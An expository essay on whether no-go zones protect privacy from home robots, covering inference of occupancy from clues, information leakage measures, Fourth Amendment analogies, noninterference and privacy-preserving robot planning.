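The score depended heavily on how regular the person was. In one household, the time when someone used the toothpaste had a standard deviation of only five minutes, and all the methods scored 0.97 on it. For activities whose starting times had a standard deviation of more than an hour, SLaTe-PRO scored only 0.43 without questions. A robot allowed in the bathroom but not the bedroom could still get a good idea of someone's bedtime from when they use the toothpaste.

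SLaTe-PRO chooses its questions by expected information gain, which is also used as a novelty reward for exploring robots. One of its questions is "Will you be socializing soon?" This may feel intrusive, but the person learns what the robot is trying to predict and can refuse to answer. If the robot counted the wine glasses instead, the person wouldn't know what it was trying to predict.

These experiments don't show how well a robot could predict what happens in a forbidden room. The people were simulated, and the models received the position of every object in the flat. A robot that couldn't enter the bedroom would miss whatever moved there, but it could still track the dishes, coats and keys in the other rooms.

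### When the routine breaks

Once a robot has learned a routine, it can notice when someone departs from it. Suppose a man makes coffee at 7:00 on average, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, and he hasn't appeared by 7:30. If his coffee times follow a normal distribution, he would be that late on only about one ordinary morning in 740. Suppose also that he is ill or away one morning in 50, and never makes coffee on those days. The probability that he is ill or away has then risen from 2% to about 94%.

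If the standard deviation were an hour, he would be at least half an hour late on 31% of ordinary mornings, so the same missing coffee would raise the probability only to about 6%. People with regular habits therefore have less privacy from a robot that knows their routine. After five mornings, the robot could estimate the first man's average coffee time to within about four and a half minutes, but its prediction would still be wrong on his first weekend or day off.

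Other clues can help the robot tell why the routine has changed. If he is away, nothing in the house moves and his coat is gone. If he is ill, a glass and a packet of tablets may appear by the sink in mid-afternoon. Two mugs on Sunday morning and an unfamiliar pair of shoes in the hall suggest that he had a guest overnight.

The family of an older person who lives alone may want to know about a missed breakfast, but a robot that can alert them to one can also notice an overnight guest.

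*Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots* (Windl, Leusmann and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that data from ordinary smart-home devices can also reveal how many people live in a home and when they sleep and eat. In the paper's own survey, 90 people rated 12 imagined smart assistants, and were more concerned about their privacy the more freely an assistant could move around. Their concern makes sense here, because a robot that can visit more rooms can combine more clues.

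### Guessing from a picture

A robot with a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, may not need weeks of observation. The model has already learned from its training data what many household objects suggest about their owners. If the robot sees a folded pram in the hall and baby bottles on the draining board, it could guess that a baby sleeps in the forbidden bedroom.

*Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of these models on images where the clues to someone's personal attributes did not come from a picture of the person. An image of an ordinary-looking living room, for example, could reveal these attributes. The models inferred them with up to 77.6% accuracy. More capable models did better, so newer ones would probably score higher.

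*The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models could guess personal attributes from 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China. The models were more accurate than human evaluators on every attribute. They relied mainly on the person in the video to guess physical traits and occupation, while their guesses about income were linked to surrounding objects. The results may not carry over to a robot looking at an empty hallway, because the participants had already published the videos online and people appeared in about 80% of them.

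The models' explanations for their guesses were often unreliable. For example, the explanations often listed mobile phones as important clues, although phones made the guesses less accurate. An owner who asked the robot's model which object had revealed something might hide the wrong one.

Income may also be harder to infer than these results suggest. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used synthetic social media profiles, every model scored below 6 on income, while the top models scored between about 64 and 78 on occupation and hobbies. People mention their jobs and hobbies online much more often than their salaries. A robot would have different evidence, such as the furniture and the post on the doormat.

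A robot also sees far more than one picture. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) describes a system that looks for patterns across a person's photos. The dataset for testing it contains 2,510 images, ten from each of 251 people. The system was particularly good at inferring abstract attributes such as personality, which require evidence from several situations. A robot could photograph ten different parts of a home in a few minutes.

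*Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026) tested a vision-language model on a cleaning robot in a home. The robot recognised from a low, partly blocked position that someone on a sofa was watching television. It postponed cleaning because of the noise. The trial covered only three situations, so it shows that the idea can work but not how often it fails.

None of these accuracy figures can replace the invented ratios for the shoes and coat, because the figures concern lasting attributes such as occupation, while whether someone is in the bedroom can change from minute to minute. But lasting attributes can be harder to protect in one respect, since a single picture may reveal them.

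### What the restriction itself gives away

The no-go zone's settings can also be clues. If the owner labels the zone "Nursery", the label reveals what the room is for. If the zone is active from 22:30 to 6:45 on weekdays and until 9:00 at weekends, those hours effectively give the household's sleep schedule. The time limits families asked for in the earlier design study could therefore reveal their routines.

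*Gathering dust and data*, an article on the security company blog WeLiveSecurity, similarly says that a robot vacuum's cleaning schedule can reveal its owner's daily routine, and that the size and layout of the home on a saved map can suggest the owner's income. It gives no measurements of how accurate such guesses are.

A robot can still learn about a bedroom that is left off its map. Mapping the surrounding rooms may leave a blank area of 4 m by 4 m with a door onto the corridor. That is too big for a cupboard, and if the robot has already found the kitchen, bathroom and living room, the blank area is probably a bedroom.

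How much a zone reveals about whether someone is in the room now depends on when the owner turns it on. Suppose someone is in the bedroom half the time, and the owner turns the zone on whenever the room is occupied and off whenever it is empty. The zone's status then leaks the full 1 bit of information about occupancy. If the owner also leaves it on for 20% of the time the room is empty, it still leaks 0.61 bits, as much as the shoes, coat and crockery together. A zone that is always on leaks nothing about whether someone is there now, so households that want to hide this should leave it on all the time, even if the robot then never cleans the bedroom.

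A closed door works the same way. Suppose the bedroom door is shut at three in the afternoon on 90% of the days when someone is ill in bed and on 5% of other days. If illness keeps someone in bed one day in 50, a shut door at that hour raises the probability that someone is ill in bed from 2% to about 27%. If the household always keeps the door shut, the robot learns nothing about illness from seeing it shut.

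In *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger give the example of an open door, which suggests that whoever left it open was in a hurry.

### Why a boundary around the bedroom does not help

The robot inferred that the woman was in bed from the shoes she had taken off in the hall and the bowl she had used in the kitchen before she went to bed. Nothing had to cross the bedroom boundary while the robot watched, so even if the bedroom were lined with lead to block light, sound and radio waves, the odds that she was there would still be 67.5 to 1.

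Extending the no-go zone to the hall would help only if it also kept the shoes and coat out of the robot's sight. The robot would then have only the crockery as a clue, and the average leakage would fall from 0.61 bits to about 0.15. Hiding the crockery as well would mean keeping the robot out of the kitchen, where it may do most of its work.

She could also remove the clues herself, but tidying up only when she goes to bed would create a new clue. To reveal nothing, she would have to leave the hall and kitchen looking the same whether she was going to bed or going out.

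## When is forbidding a location enough?

A household may keep a robot out of a room because someone doesn't want it near them, because the room contains something fragile, or because the household wants to keep a fact private. Forbidding the location can fully prevent unwanted approaches and collisions, because both depend on where the robot's body is. It may fail to keep a fact private, because a robot can sense things well beyond its body.

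A forbidden zone around a vase is enough to protect it if the zone is big enough. If a round robot has a radius of 17 cm and its estimate of its own position can be off by 5 cm, the planner must keep the robot's centre at least 22 cm from the vase. For a humanoid, the rule also has to cover the arms.

Protecting a person from being approached is a form of privacy, though not one about information. Rueben, Grimm and colleagues (2017), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy Constructs for Privacy-Sensitive Robotics*, divide privacy into four kinds:

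- informational privacy, over personal information
- physical privacy, over personal space and territory
- psychological privacy, over thoughts and values
- social privacy, over dealings with other people, including the wish to be alone

A no-go zone directly serves physical privacy and the wish to be alone. Rueben and Smart (2016), in *Privacy in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that a robot can spoil someone's solitude because people often respond to machines as if they were people. They also describe the philosopher James Rachels's argument that company changes how we behave, so people who can't control who is with them lose some freedom even if they have nothing to hide. The mother in the design study who wanted to watch a film without a robot in the room had this kind of concern.

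Even physical privacy involves more than keeping the robot out of a room. Rueben and colleagues cite the psychologist Irwin Altman, who distinguished entering someone's territory from disturbing it in other ways, such as making too much noise. A vacuum running outside a bedroom at six in the morning can wake the people inside without entering the forbidden zone. Rueben and colleagues also suggest measuring modesty by asking whether someone would feel comfortable changing their shirt while a robot stares at them. A robot could cause this discomfort by watching from the doorway, without entering the room.

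For information, the place often matters less than who learns the fact. Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that information should be gathered and shared according to the norms of the setting. If a woman is in bed with flu, her visiting nurse may properly know it. If the robot tells the woman's employer, it breaks the norms under which she let the nurse know, even though it never entered the bedroom.

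Contextual integrity has become a dominant account of privacy among policy-minded scholars in law and computer science, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, a critique of the theory. The theory describes a flow of information by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it passes. A no-go zone doesn't specify any of these. The theory can help a household decide which facts to protect and from whom, but the household still has to find out whether a no-go zone protects those facts.

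### Police outside the house

American courts have faced a similar problem with police who learn about a private place without entering it. The courts decide these cases under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people against unreasonable searches. As Rueben and Smart point out, the amendment restrains only agents of the government. The cases therefore don't bind a household's robot and are useful here only as an analogy.

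The U.S. Supreme Court's *Katz v. United States* (1967) concerned a man who passed on betting information from a public telephone booth. FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of the booth and recorded his side of the calls. The government argued that this was not a search because nobody had entered the booth. The Court disagreed, holding that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places" and that it made no difference whether the device penetrated the wall.

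The booth was partly glass, so anyone could see the caller. The Court held that he had shut the door to keep out "the uninvited ear", and that he did not lose this protection by being visible. Someone behind a glass balcony door might likewise accept that the robot can see her but object to it recording her phone call.

In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that federal agents had conducted a search when they pointed a thermal imager at a house from a car across the street. The imager showed that the roof over the garage and one side wall were unusually warm, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. Under the Court's rule, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn anything about the inside of a home that they could not otherwise have learned without physically entering, at least if the technology is "not in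 general public use".

The government had argued that the imager only measured heat leaving the outside of the house. The majority answered that a powerful directional microphone also picks up only sound that has left a house. Similarly, the light under a bedroom door has already reached the corridor when the robot sees it, but it still carries information about the bedroom.

The dissenting judges replied that heat, like the smell of cooking, becomes public once it leaves a building, and that drawing conclusions from it cannot be a search. The majority agreed that an inference alone is not a search, but objected to the measurement behind the agents' inference. A household rule based on that objection would not cover a robot that sees shoes in the hall and infers that their owner is in bed, because the robot has measured nothing that came from the bedroom.

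The dissent also criticised the exception for technology in general public use, because the threat to privacy is likely to grow as such equipment spreads. Similarly, if households judged a robot's sensors by what is normal, people would have less protection from camera robots as those robots became common.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) came closest to a location rule. Police had brought a drug-sniffing dog onto a man's front porch, where it detected marijuana inside the house. The Court held that this was a search because the officers had physically entered his property to gather evidence without permission, so it didn't need to decide what privacy he could expect under *Katz*. Case Clips (2013), a digest from the Indiana courts, quotes the majority's view that starting from property rights "keeps easy cases easy".

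Anyone may walk up to a front door, so the Court still had to explain why the officers had no permission. It reasoned that visitors may knock, wait briefly and leave, but may not search the porch with a dog. Such permission is limited to a purpose as well as an area. Similarly, an owner who lets a robot use the corridor to reach the kitchen has not necessarily agreed to let it park there and study the bedroom. The owner cannot set that limit with an ordinary no-go zone.

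Pollack and Tokson (2025) warn against relying on property in Fourth Amendment law, because doing so can make trivial physical contact decisive while ignoring much greater intrusions. A no-go zone has the same weakness, since it forbids a vacuum from crossing the boundary by 2 cm in the dark but allows a robot to film the bedroom all evening from the threshold.

### A test for protected facts

To judge whether a location restriction protects a fact, a household has to consider everything the robot could learn while obeying it. Let *S* be the protected fact, such as whether someone is in the bedroom. Let *O* be everything the robot observes, and *K* the background knowledge that the household accepts the robot will have, such as the time and the fact that people usually sleep at night. The restriction is enough if, for every behaviour it permits,

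*I*(*S*; *O* | *K*) = 0.

Here *I* is mutual information, which is leakage as defined earlier. The vertical bar means "given", so the formula counts only what the robot learns beyond *K*. For example, if *K* includes the time, looking at the clock leaks nothing.

The household has to choose *K* carefully. If *K* includes who is at home and which rooms are empty, the robot can often work out who is in the bedroom from *K* alone. The leakage would then be zero, but only because *K* already revealed who was there.

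The words "for every behaviour it permits" matter most for an exploring robot. A robot that always drives straight past the bedroom may learn little about it, but if the rule also lets the robot stop and turn its camera, the test has to cover that too. A novelty reward could lead the robot to find the most revealing behaviour the rule allows. If the robot can only follow one fixed route, checking that route is enough.

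In practice, a household may have to accept a small leakage *ε* instead of zero. But a low average can include rare, serious leaks. If the bedroom door blows open one night in a thousand and the robot then learns a 1-bit fact, the average leakage is only 0.001 bits per night, even though the robot learns the whole fact that night. A household that cares about this should also limit how much the robot can learn on any single occasion.

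The limit should also cover the robot's whole stay. Suppose the protected fact is whether a couple sleep in separate rooms, and each night gives the robot a clue that is right 56% of the time. One clue leaks about 0.01 bits. If the errors are independent and the arrangement doesn't change, the majority of 100 clues is right about 89% of the time.

### What a better model could find later

The test doesn't depend on how clever the robot's software is. If *f* is any program that processes the observations without receiving other information about *S*, then

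*I*(*S*; *f*(*O*) | *K*) ≤ *I*(*S*; *O* | *K*).

Processing can make information easier to use, but it can't add any. No future model can recover a protected fact from observations that contain no information about it. If the observations do contain some, today's model failing to recover the fact offers little protection for stored data, because a later model might succeed.

The blank-wall experiment shows that looking at data can be a misleading way to judge whether they are harmless. A household that watched one of those videos and judged it harmless would have been wrong. Someone could also run a new model on an old recording years later.

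New facts can have the same effect as a new model. Suppose the robot photographs an unfamiliar pair of shoes in the hall one night. Weeks later, the owner introduces a colleague who is wearing them, and the old photograph now suggests who stayed over. Observations can reveal more together than separately, so *O* has to include everything the robot keeps and everything it observes later.

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) discusses a similar difficulty with raw data such as GPS coordinates. Because the numbers appear to have no meaning, people may not apply the norms they would apply to a statement about where someone was. A household could overlook a robot's log of faint echoes or floor vibrations for the same reason.

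### Noninterference

A robot that films a forbidden room from the threshold obeys the rule against entering but can still learn what is inside. Computer scientists faced the same problem long before home robots had cameras. Early models of computer security mostly described access control, meaning rules about who may read or change what. Rushby (1992) explains in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* that it is easy to build an obviously insecure system that follows the letter of such rules but not their intent.

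In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed noninterference as an alternative. One part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing the first part does can affect what the second part later observes. The definition doesn't depend on any particular mechanism, such as files or walls.

Rushby writes the test as

test(*α*, *a*) = test(purge(*α*, dom(*a*)), *a*).

In a home, *α* is a sequence of actions, and *a* is an action by the robot, such as looking down the corridor. "Test" gives what the robot then observes, and dom(*a*) is whoever performed *a*, here the robot. "Purge" deletes every action by parts of the system that must not affect the robot, which in this case is everything done in the bedroom.

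Suppose someone boils the kettle in the kitchen, and someone else turns on a lamp in the bedroom. Purging leaves only the kettle. If the bedroom door is open, the robot sees a lit room after the full sequence and a dark one after the purged sequence, so the test fails. If no light, sound or other effect of the lamp gets past the door, the two views are identical and the test passes. The definition requires the test to pass for every possible sequence.

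Nobody could test every sequence of actions, but Rushby presents a theorem that replaces this task with checking three conditions on single steps. Two states that look the same to the robot must produce the same observation, and they must still look the same after the same action. An action in the bedroom must also leave the robot's view unchanged. Engineers can check such conditions for software that has a precise description. To check them for a home, they would need an equally precise model of how light, sound and people move through it.

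Noninterference and the mutual-information test can also disagree. Suppose a woman takes off her shoes in the hall and goes to bed. Deleting everything she does in the bedroom doesn't change what the robot sees, so noninterference holds. But the shoes she left on her way reveal that she is probably in bed, so the mutual-information test detects a leak. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* separates information flow from information sharing, and the shoes are closer to sharing. Nothing travels from the bedroom to the robot, but the shoes and the bedroom both carry information about the same evening.

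Noninterference can also fail for a bedroom as a whole without the robot learning whether anyone is in it. This happens if the robot hears a bedroom alarm clock that rings for one minute at seven every day, whether or not anyone is there.

Noninterference guarantees zero leakage if what happens in the bedroom is also independent, given *K*, of everything the robot can observe elsewhere. A well-sealed bedroom could in principle satisfy noninterference, but independence is much harder to achieve in ordinary life because the same people use the bedroom and the kitchen.

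### Six cases

A vacuum with only bump sensors nearly passes. Suppose its owner wants to hide whether someone is in the bedroom and lays a board across the doorway. Hitting the board produces the same signal whether or not anyone is inside, but a person inside might have left shoes in the hall, causing extra bumps. If the vacuum records an unusually large number of bumps on 60% of days when someone is in the bedroom and 40% of days when nobody is, and the two kinds of day are equally common, the leakage is about 0.03 bits. Most households would probably accept that, especially if the vacuum deletes the record after each run, so the location restriction is enough here.

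Forbidding a location can also be enough to keep a robot from learning about the contents of a closed drawer. Suppose a desk drawer contains old letters, and no part of a humanoid robot may come within half a metre of the desk. The robot can't open the drawer, and the letters don't affect anything outside it, so the robot learns nothing about them unless someone takes them out in front of it. This would not work as well for medicine, because the owner might leave the packet beside a glass of water after taking a tablet.

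Forbidding a robot to enter a bedroom is clearly not enough if the robot has a camera and the door is open. In the example bedroom, the robot can see 60% of the floor from 1 m outside the door. Suppose the room is occupied half the time, a person inside is equally likely to be anywhere on the floor, and the robot recognises anyone it sees. One look then gives it about 0.40 bits of information about whether someone is in the room. If it drives past with its camera turned towards the door, it sees 93% of the floor and gains about 0.81 bits. The no-go zone permits both, so it should be judged by the higher figure, and a longer stay could reveal more.

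Forbidding a room may be enough to hide some facts if the door is shut and the robot's microphones are off. The robot then cannot see what someone inside is wearing or which book they are reading, and it usually has no other way to find out. However, it could still learn whether someone is in the room from light under the door, vibrations in the floor or shoes in the hall.

The no-go zone also adds little protection in this case, because a robot without arms can't enter a closed room anyway. The zone matters only once someone opens the door. For a humanoid, the zone is useful because it also stops the robot from opening the door and going in. Switching the microphones off limits what the robot senses wherever it is, so it isn't a location restriction.

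Forbidding the bedroom does not protect a fact that the robot can learn in the kitchen. Suppose someone keeps their epilepsy tablets next to the kettle and wants the robot to load the dishwasher. The robot can read the label while it does so. Moving the tablets to a closed drawer would help, though the robot might still notice a glass of water at the same time every day.

Finally, if someone only wants to keep the robot away from the bed, a no-go zone with a suitable margin is enough, and the leakage formula is irrelevant. They may know that the robot can hear them snoring from the corridor and not mind, as long as it doesn't come in. If they would also mind it watching from the doorway, the zone alone isn't enough, because it only keeps the robot at a distance.

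### Why location rules are still worth having

Owners can draw a no-go zone on a map of their home and understand it without knowing anything about sensors or probability. To use the leakage test directly, they would have to list protected facts, decide what the robot may already know and choose an acceptable number of bits. Almost all the households in the design study asked for limits on where and when a robot could operate, and few seem likely to ask for a limit on conditional mutual information.

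People can also see when a robot breaks the rule. A child or guest who knows the robot shouldn't be in the bedroom can notice it there without opening an app. But nobody can tell by looking at a robot whether it has used shoes and crockery to work out who is asleep.

Enforcement takes little computation as well. A home of 100 square metres, divided into squares 5 cm across, has 40,000 squares, and the planner only needs to mark the ones inside the zone. Checking the robot's position ten times a second means 864,000 checks a day, which a modern processor can handle easily. The owner can also add a physical barrier that works even if the software fails.

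A no-go zone is easier to check than leakage because staying out of it is a safety property, the computer science term for a claim that a system will not do a particular undesirable thing. A single accurate position recorded inside the zone proves a breach. Leakage can't be checked from a single record, because how much a photograph of the hall reveals about the bedroom depends on what the robot would have seen if the protected fact had been different.

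*Mathematical Models of Computer Security* adds that developers can use established methods to preserve safety properties as they turn a design into a working system step by step, but security properties tend not to survive this process. Suppose the bedroom is a no-go zone, and a design lets the robot spend the night at either of two chargers outside it. A programmer then makes the robot use the farther charger whenever it hears someone in the bedroom, to avoid disturbing them. The robot still stays out of the bedroom, but anyone who sees its position in the app can now tell whether the room is occupied.

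A no-go zone drawn in advance has another advantage: it applies before the robot knows what is in the room. Without one, a robot outside a bedroom may have to look inside to find out whether there is anything private to see. The majority in *Kyllo* recognised the same problem with thermal scans. The government had suggested that a scan should count as a search only if it revealed intimate details, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this partly because officers could not know beforehand what a scan would reveal.

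A zone can be useful even when it fails the leakage test. It stops the robot from opening drawers, reading letters at close range and looking behind furniture. Extending it down the corridor also narrows the view through an open door. But an owner who sees the zone on the map may believe the room is private and leave the door open.

Not every home has room for such boundaries. Pollack and Tokson object that legal protection based on property may protect the most disadvantaged people least, because property is unequally distributed. No-go zones could have the same problem. A family in a large house can close a whole corridor to the robot to keep it away from a bedroom. In a one-room flat, the owner can keep the robot 1.5 m from the bed, but it will probably still see the bed from the kitchen.

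## Can the rule be put on information instead?

A household could tell its robot not to find out whether anyone is in the bedroom, instead of telling it to stay out. That rule would apply wherever the robot is, so it would cover clues from the open door, the mirror, the creaking floor and the shoes in the hall.

But a rule about information is much harder to follow. The robot may have to perceive something before it can recognise it as protected, and the household can't list every protected fact. The robot also needs some of the protected information to do useful work, and a harmless observation can reveal a protected fact when combined with background knowledge. Each of these problems has a partial solution.

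### Looking in order to look away

To blur a person in bed, software first has to find the person in the image. By then the robot has observed the protected fact, even if it stores only the blurred version.

The best answer is to discard the data at the sensor. A chip inside the camera could find people, black them out and pass on only the edited image, so the robot's planner, memory and novelty reward never receive the original. Deleting the data later protects less well. Zhang and Shell (2018), in *Complete characterization of a class of privacy-preserving tracking problems*, point out that an intruder who has taken over a robot may also control the deletion step, and may copy the data elsewhere first.

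The chip will sometimes fail. Suppose it misses a person in 1% of images. If a robot stands at the bedroom door for a minute and takes ten images a second, about six of its 600 images would show the person, and one is enough to reveal that someone is there.

Even a chip that never fails can reveal that someone is in the room. A blacked-out or blurred figure still shows that the bed is occupied, and so does a gap in the recording if the chip drops images only when it finds someone. To avoid this, the chip would have to treat the view the same way whether or not anyone is in the room, for instance by blacking out everything beyond the door. It would then only need to recognise the doorway.

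### Secrets nobody thought to list

A couple listing what the robot must not learn might include whether someone is in the bedroom but forget the pregnancy test in the bathroom bin. They also can't foresee which observations, harmless on their own, will reveal something when combined. Twenty yes-or-no observations make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, more than anyone will check. The list itself can also reveal private information. If a woman enters "don't learn whether I'm pregnant" in an app she shares with her family, she may tell them more than the robot would have.

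The household can instead list what information each task may use and forbid everything else. A vacuum would get the layout of the floor but not the names of the objects on it, which protects the pregnancy test without anyone having to mention it.

A list of permitted data limits what a program receives, but not what it can work out from that data. *Residual inference* means working out a protected fact from data after the fact itself has been removed. For example, a robot that tidies the hall has to know where the shoes are, and it may be able to tell from the shoes who is at home.

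### Sending each program only what it needs

In Xu and Ayday's design, from *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026), the robot's own perception software can recognise everything in view. When another program, such as a route planner or a cloud service, needs data, the robot sends it a description made for that task. Xu and Ayday measured residual inference, which is how much an attacker could infer from the description, for three household tasks.

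The experiment split 120 simulated household scenes into 80 for training the attack programs, 20 for choosing the best version of each, and 20 for testing the chosen versions without further changes. The attackers knew how the robot had made its descriptions and could use everything in them, but had no camera images and none of the labels the robot had held back.

In some attacks, the attacker tried to infer the type of room, whether it contained privacy-sensitive objects, or what a particular object was. In another, the attacker tried to match an altered description to its scene. Xu and Ayday took one description from each of the 20 test scenes, made a copy of each with some features removed and noise added to the numbers, and had the attacker pick the scene each copy came from. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

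For navigation, they compared three map formats. The metric map gives real positions and distances. The normalised map keeps the shape of the free floor but not its original position or scale. The topological map records only which points are connected. The last two columns of the table give F1 scores averaged over the categories.

| Map format | Routes completed | Matched to its scene | Room type | Private objects |
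|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | 1.000 | 0.970 | 0.736 | 0.928 |
| Normalised | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.479 | 0.412 |
| Topological | 1.000 | 0.782 | 0.558 | 0.567 |
| Attacker without the map | – | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.444 |

Over 1,000 trips, the planner always reached its goal, and the average path length was the same for all three formats. Sending the metric map therefore makes the robot's home much easier to match without improving either measure.

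Removing more information did not always help, so an engineer can't assume that a map with less information is safer. The topological map has no coordinates or distances, yet the attacker matched it more often than the normalised map. Xu and Ayday then repeated the navigation test with 120 simulated houses from another collection, many of which could have several rooms. The metric map was again the easiest to match, at 1.000, but this time the normalised map was easier to match than the topological one, at 0.573 compared with 0.497.

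These matching rates do not show how often someone could recognise a real home, because the damaged copy came from the same description as the original. A robot that maps a real home again a month later will find the chairs in different places.

The results also depended on how much of the description each attack used. Xu and Ayday audited 33 combinations of a format and an attack, and found that only seven made sufficient use of the description. The other 26 used only part of it or a summary, so Xu and Ayday tried fuller inputs from the same description. For private objects in the metric map, the score rose from 0.405 to 0.928. Before the audit, the attack did no better than always giving the most common answer, so an engineer could have concluded that the map was harmless.

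The second task was to go to an object, such as a mug. When the robot sent the object's label, any recipient knew what it was looking for, so the attacker's score for the object's category was 1.000. When the robot located the target on its own and sent only the target's region, the score fell to 0.077, and the robot still succeeded 99.5% of the time. Sending a point on the route map instead lowered the score to 0.053 with the same success rate.

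This hid the target but little else. With all five ways of referring to the target, the attacker scored 0.644 on the type of room and 0.913 on private objects, because each description still included the layout needed to plan a route. This would help a household hide which medicine the robot was fetching, but not what kind of room it was in.

The third task was to avoid collisions. The robot sent plain boxes with the positions and sizes of the obstacles but no names. The attacker scored 0.704 at identifying the objects' categories from these boxes, since a box with the dimensions of a toilet is probably a toilet. Rounding every position and size to one decimal place lowered that score to 0.556, but it also lowered the collision checker's F1 score from 1.000 to 0.950. The attacker still identified the type of room perfectly. Its score on private objects rose from 0.844 to 0.928, though this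 may be chance because there were only 20 test scenes.

Xu and Ayday did not test what an attacker could learn from many descriptions of the same home over time, though a working robot would send them every day. Their design also restricts only what leaves the robot, not what the robot learns. An exploring robot could still look through the bedroom door, collect its novelty reward and remember who was there.

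### Knowing a secret without giving it away

People can learn from a robot's movements as well as from the descriptions it shares. In *Finding plans subject to stipulations on what information they divulge*, Zhang, Shell and O'Kane (2018) look for plans that complete a task while limiting what an observer can infer from the robot's actions and readings.

In the paper's main example, a robot inspects a nuclear facility to tell inspectors whether its radioactivity is high or low. The facility is either a pebble-bed reactor or a breeder reactor, and the right place to measure depends on which. The type of reactor is secret, but if the robot may never learn it, the robot can't know where to measure and the task is impossible. So the robot has to learn the type without revealing it to the observer.

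The robot goes to a spot where a blue light reveals the type, then drives to the matching place, takes the measurement and leaves. An observer who saw all of this would learn the type from the reading at the blue light, or from where the robot stopped to measure. The robot therefore needs a *disclosure policy*, a rule *h* that turns each action or reading into what the observer receives. If *h* turns two different actions into the same signal, the observer can't tell them apart.

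After the robot has gone through a sequence of events *s*, the observer is left with a set of possible situations:

*E*(*s*) = {situation after *s*′ : *h*(*s*′) = *h*(*s*) and *s*′ is possible}.

Here *s*′ is any sequence that would have looked the same. Protecting the type requires *E* to always contain at least one situation with each kind of reactor. Reporting the result requires every situation left in *E* at the end to have the same radioactivity. If the level is high, the observer could finish with both "pebble-bed, high" and "breeder, high" still possible.

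The researchers' software found a plan in 11 seconds on a three-by-four grid when given a disclosure policy. When it had to find the plan and the policy together, it returned no result in a reasonable time.

It did solve a smaller problem, in which a robot on a five-sided track had to reach a charging station without revealing which of two stations it had used. Although the robot could have left the track at the next step, the plan sent it forward six times, so it completed at least one lap before turning off. The policy also made the two exits look the same. A home robot that protected secrets this way might take detours that baffled its owner.

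The computation needed for the joint search grows very quickly with the number of states. In the worst case, a world with 96 states and four possible moves has 2³⁸⁴ combinations of actions to consider at one step, far more than any computer could check. A home with people moving around has many more than 96 states.

The test also counts the remaining possibilities without weighing how likely each one is. Suppose the two reactor types start out equally likely and the observer ends up 99% sure of one. Both types are still in *E*, so the plan passes, although the observer has learned 0.92 of the 1 bit needed to be certain. In a home, a guest may have little privacy left if an observer is almost sure which bedroom they are in, even if the other bedroom is still possible.

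### When the observer knows the plan

What an observer can rule out depends on how much they know about the robot's plan. *What does my knowing your plans tell me?* (Zhang, Shell and O'Kane, 2018), a shorter paper by the same three researchers, gives an example set in a home. A man uses a self-driving wheelchair that avoids occupied bedrooms using motion sensors. His therapist needs to check that he gets some fresh air every day, in either the front or the back yard, but the man doesn't want to reveal which bedroom his guest is in.

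Suppose the wheelchair takes him through the main bedroom to the back yard if that room is empty, and otherwise takes him to the front yard. If the therapist doesn't know this plan, she learns from a trip to the front yard only that he went out. If she knows the plan and knows he has a guest, she can infer from the same trip that the guest is in the main bedroom. If the guest was equally likely to be in either of two bedrooms, the trip leaks 1 bit.

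Zhang and colleagues distinguish four levels of observer knowledge. The observer may know the exact plan, know that it is one of a few plans, know only that the robot is pursuing its goal, or know only how the home works. In a small test based on the wheelchair, the privacy requirement failed when the observer knew the exact plan and held when the observer knew only how the home worked.

Relying on the plan staying secret would be risky, because a manufacturer may put the same software in thousands of robots, and anyone can buy one and watch how it behaves. The wheelchair could go to the front yard every day whether or not the main bedroom is occupied, which would protect the guest even from a therapist who knows the plan. The problem is harder for an exploring robot, because its behaviour changes as it learns and even its maker may not know the plan.

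### Following a panda without knowing where it is

In the planning examples, the robot is allowed to learn the secret. A stricter rule would limit what the robot itself knows, so that nobody could get the secret by breaking into it. In 2008, Jason O'Kane posed a problem of this kind, in which a robot follows a giant panda through a nature reserve and reports roughly where the panda is. Poachers can read everything the robot collects, so the robot must never know the panda's position precisely enough for them to find it.

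O'Kane deliberately gave the robot a poor sensor that shows only which of four quadrants around the robot contains the panda. The robot can then control how much it learns by choosing its position.

Zhang and Shell asked whether such a robot can always succeed in a simpler world, where the panda moves along a line. They published a partial answer in 2016 and the complete one in 2018. The robot knows only that the panda is somewhere in an interval. That interval must never be narrower than the privacy limit *r*ₚ, or the poachers can find the panda, nor wider than the tracking limit *r*ₜ, or the robot has lost it.

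The panda can move up to *δ*/2 in either direction at each step, so the interval grows by *δ*. The sensor can then divide it into several parts and report which part the panda is in. If the interval was *L* wide and the sensor divides it into *i* equal parts, the new width is

(*L* + *δ*) / *i*.

Equal parts are best because, in the worst case, an uneven division leaves the robot with either a narrower or a wider interval.

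Suppose the privacy limit is 10 m, the tracking limit is 11 m and *δ* is 5 m. An interval of 10 m grows to 15 m. If the robot doesn't use its sensor, the interval stays wider than the tracking limit. If it divides the interval in two, each half is 7.5 m, which is narrower than the privacy limit. A better sensor could divide it into more parts, but they would be narrower still. The task is therefore impossible for every robot, even though the privacy limit is below the tracking limit.

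With a tracking limit of 16 m, the answer depends on how much the robot knows at the start. If the interval starts at 10 m, it grows to 15 m, which is allowed, and then to 20 m, which the robot halves to 10 m, so the cycle can repeat forever. If the interval starts at 12 m, it grows to 17 m, and the robot has to choose between 17 m, which is too wide, and 8.5 m, which is too narrow.

With a tracking limit of 20 m, the robot can succeed from any permitted start. Zhang and Shell show more generally that for a slow target, where *δ* is no larger than the privacy limit, the tracking limit must be at least twice the privacy limit to guarantee this.

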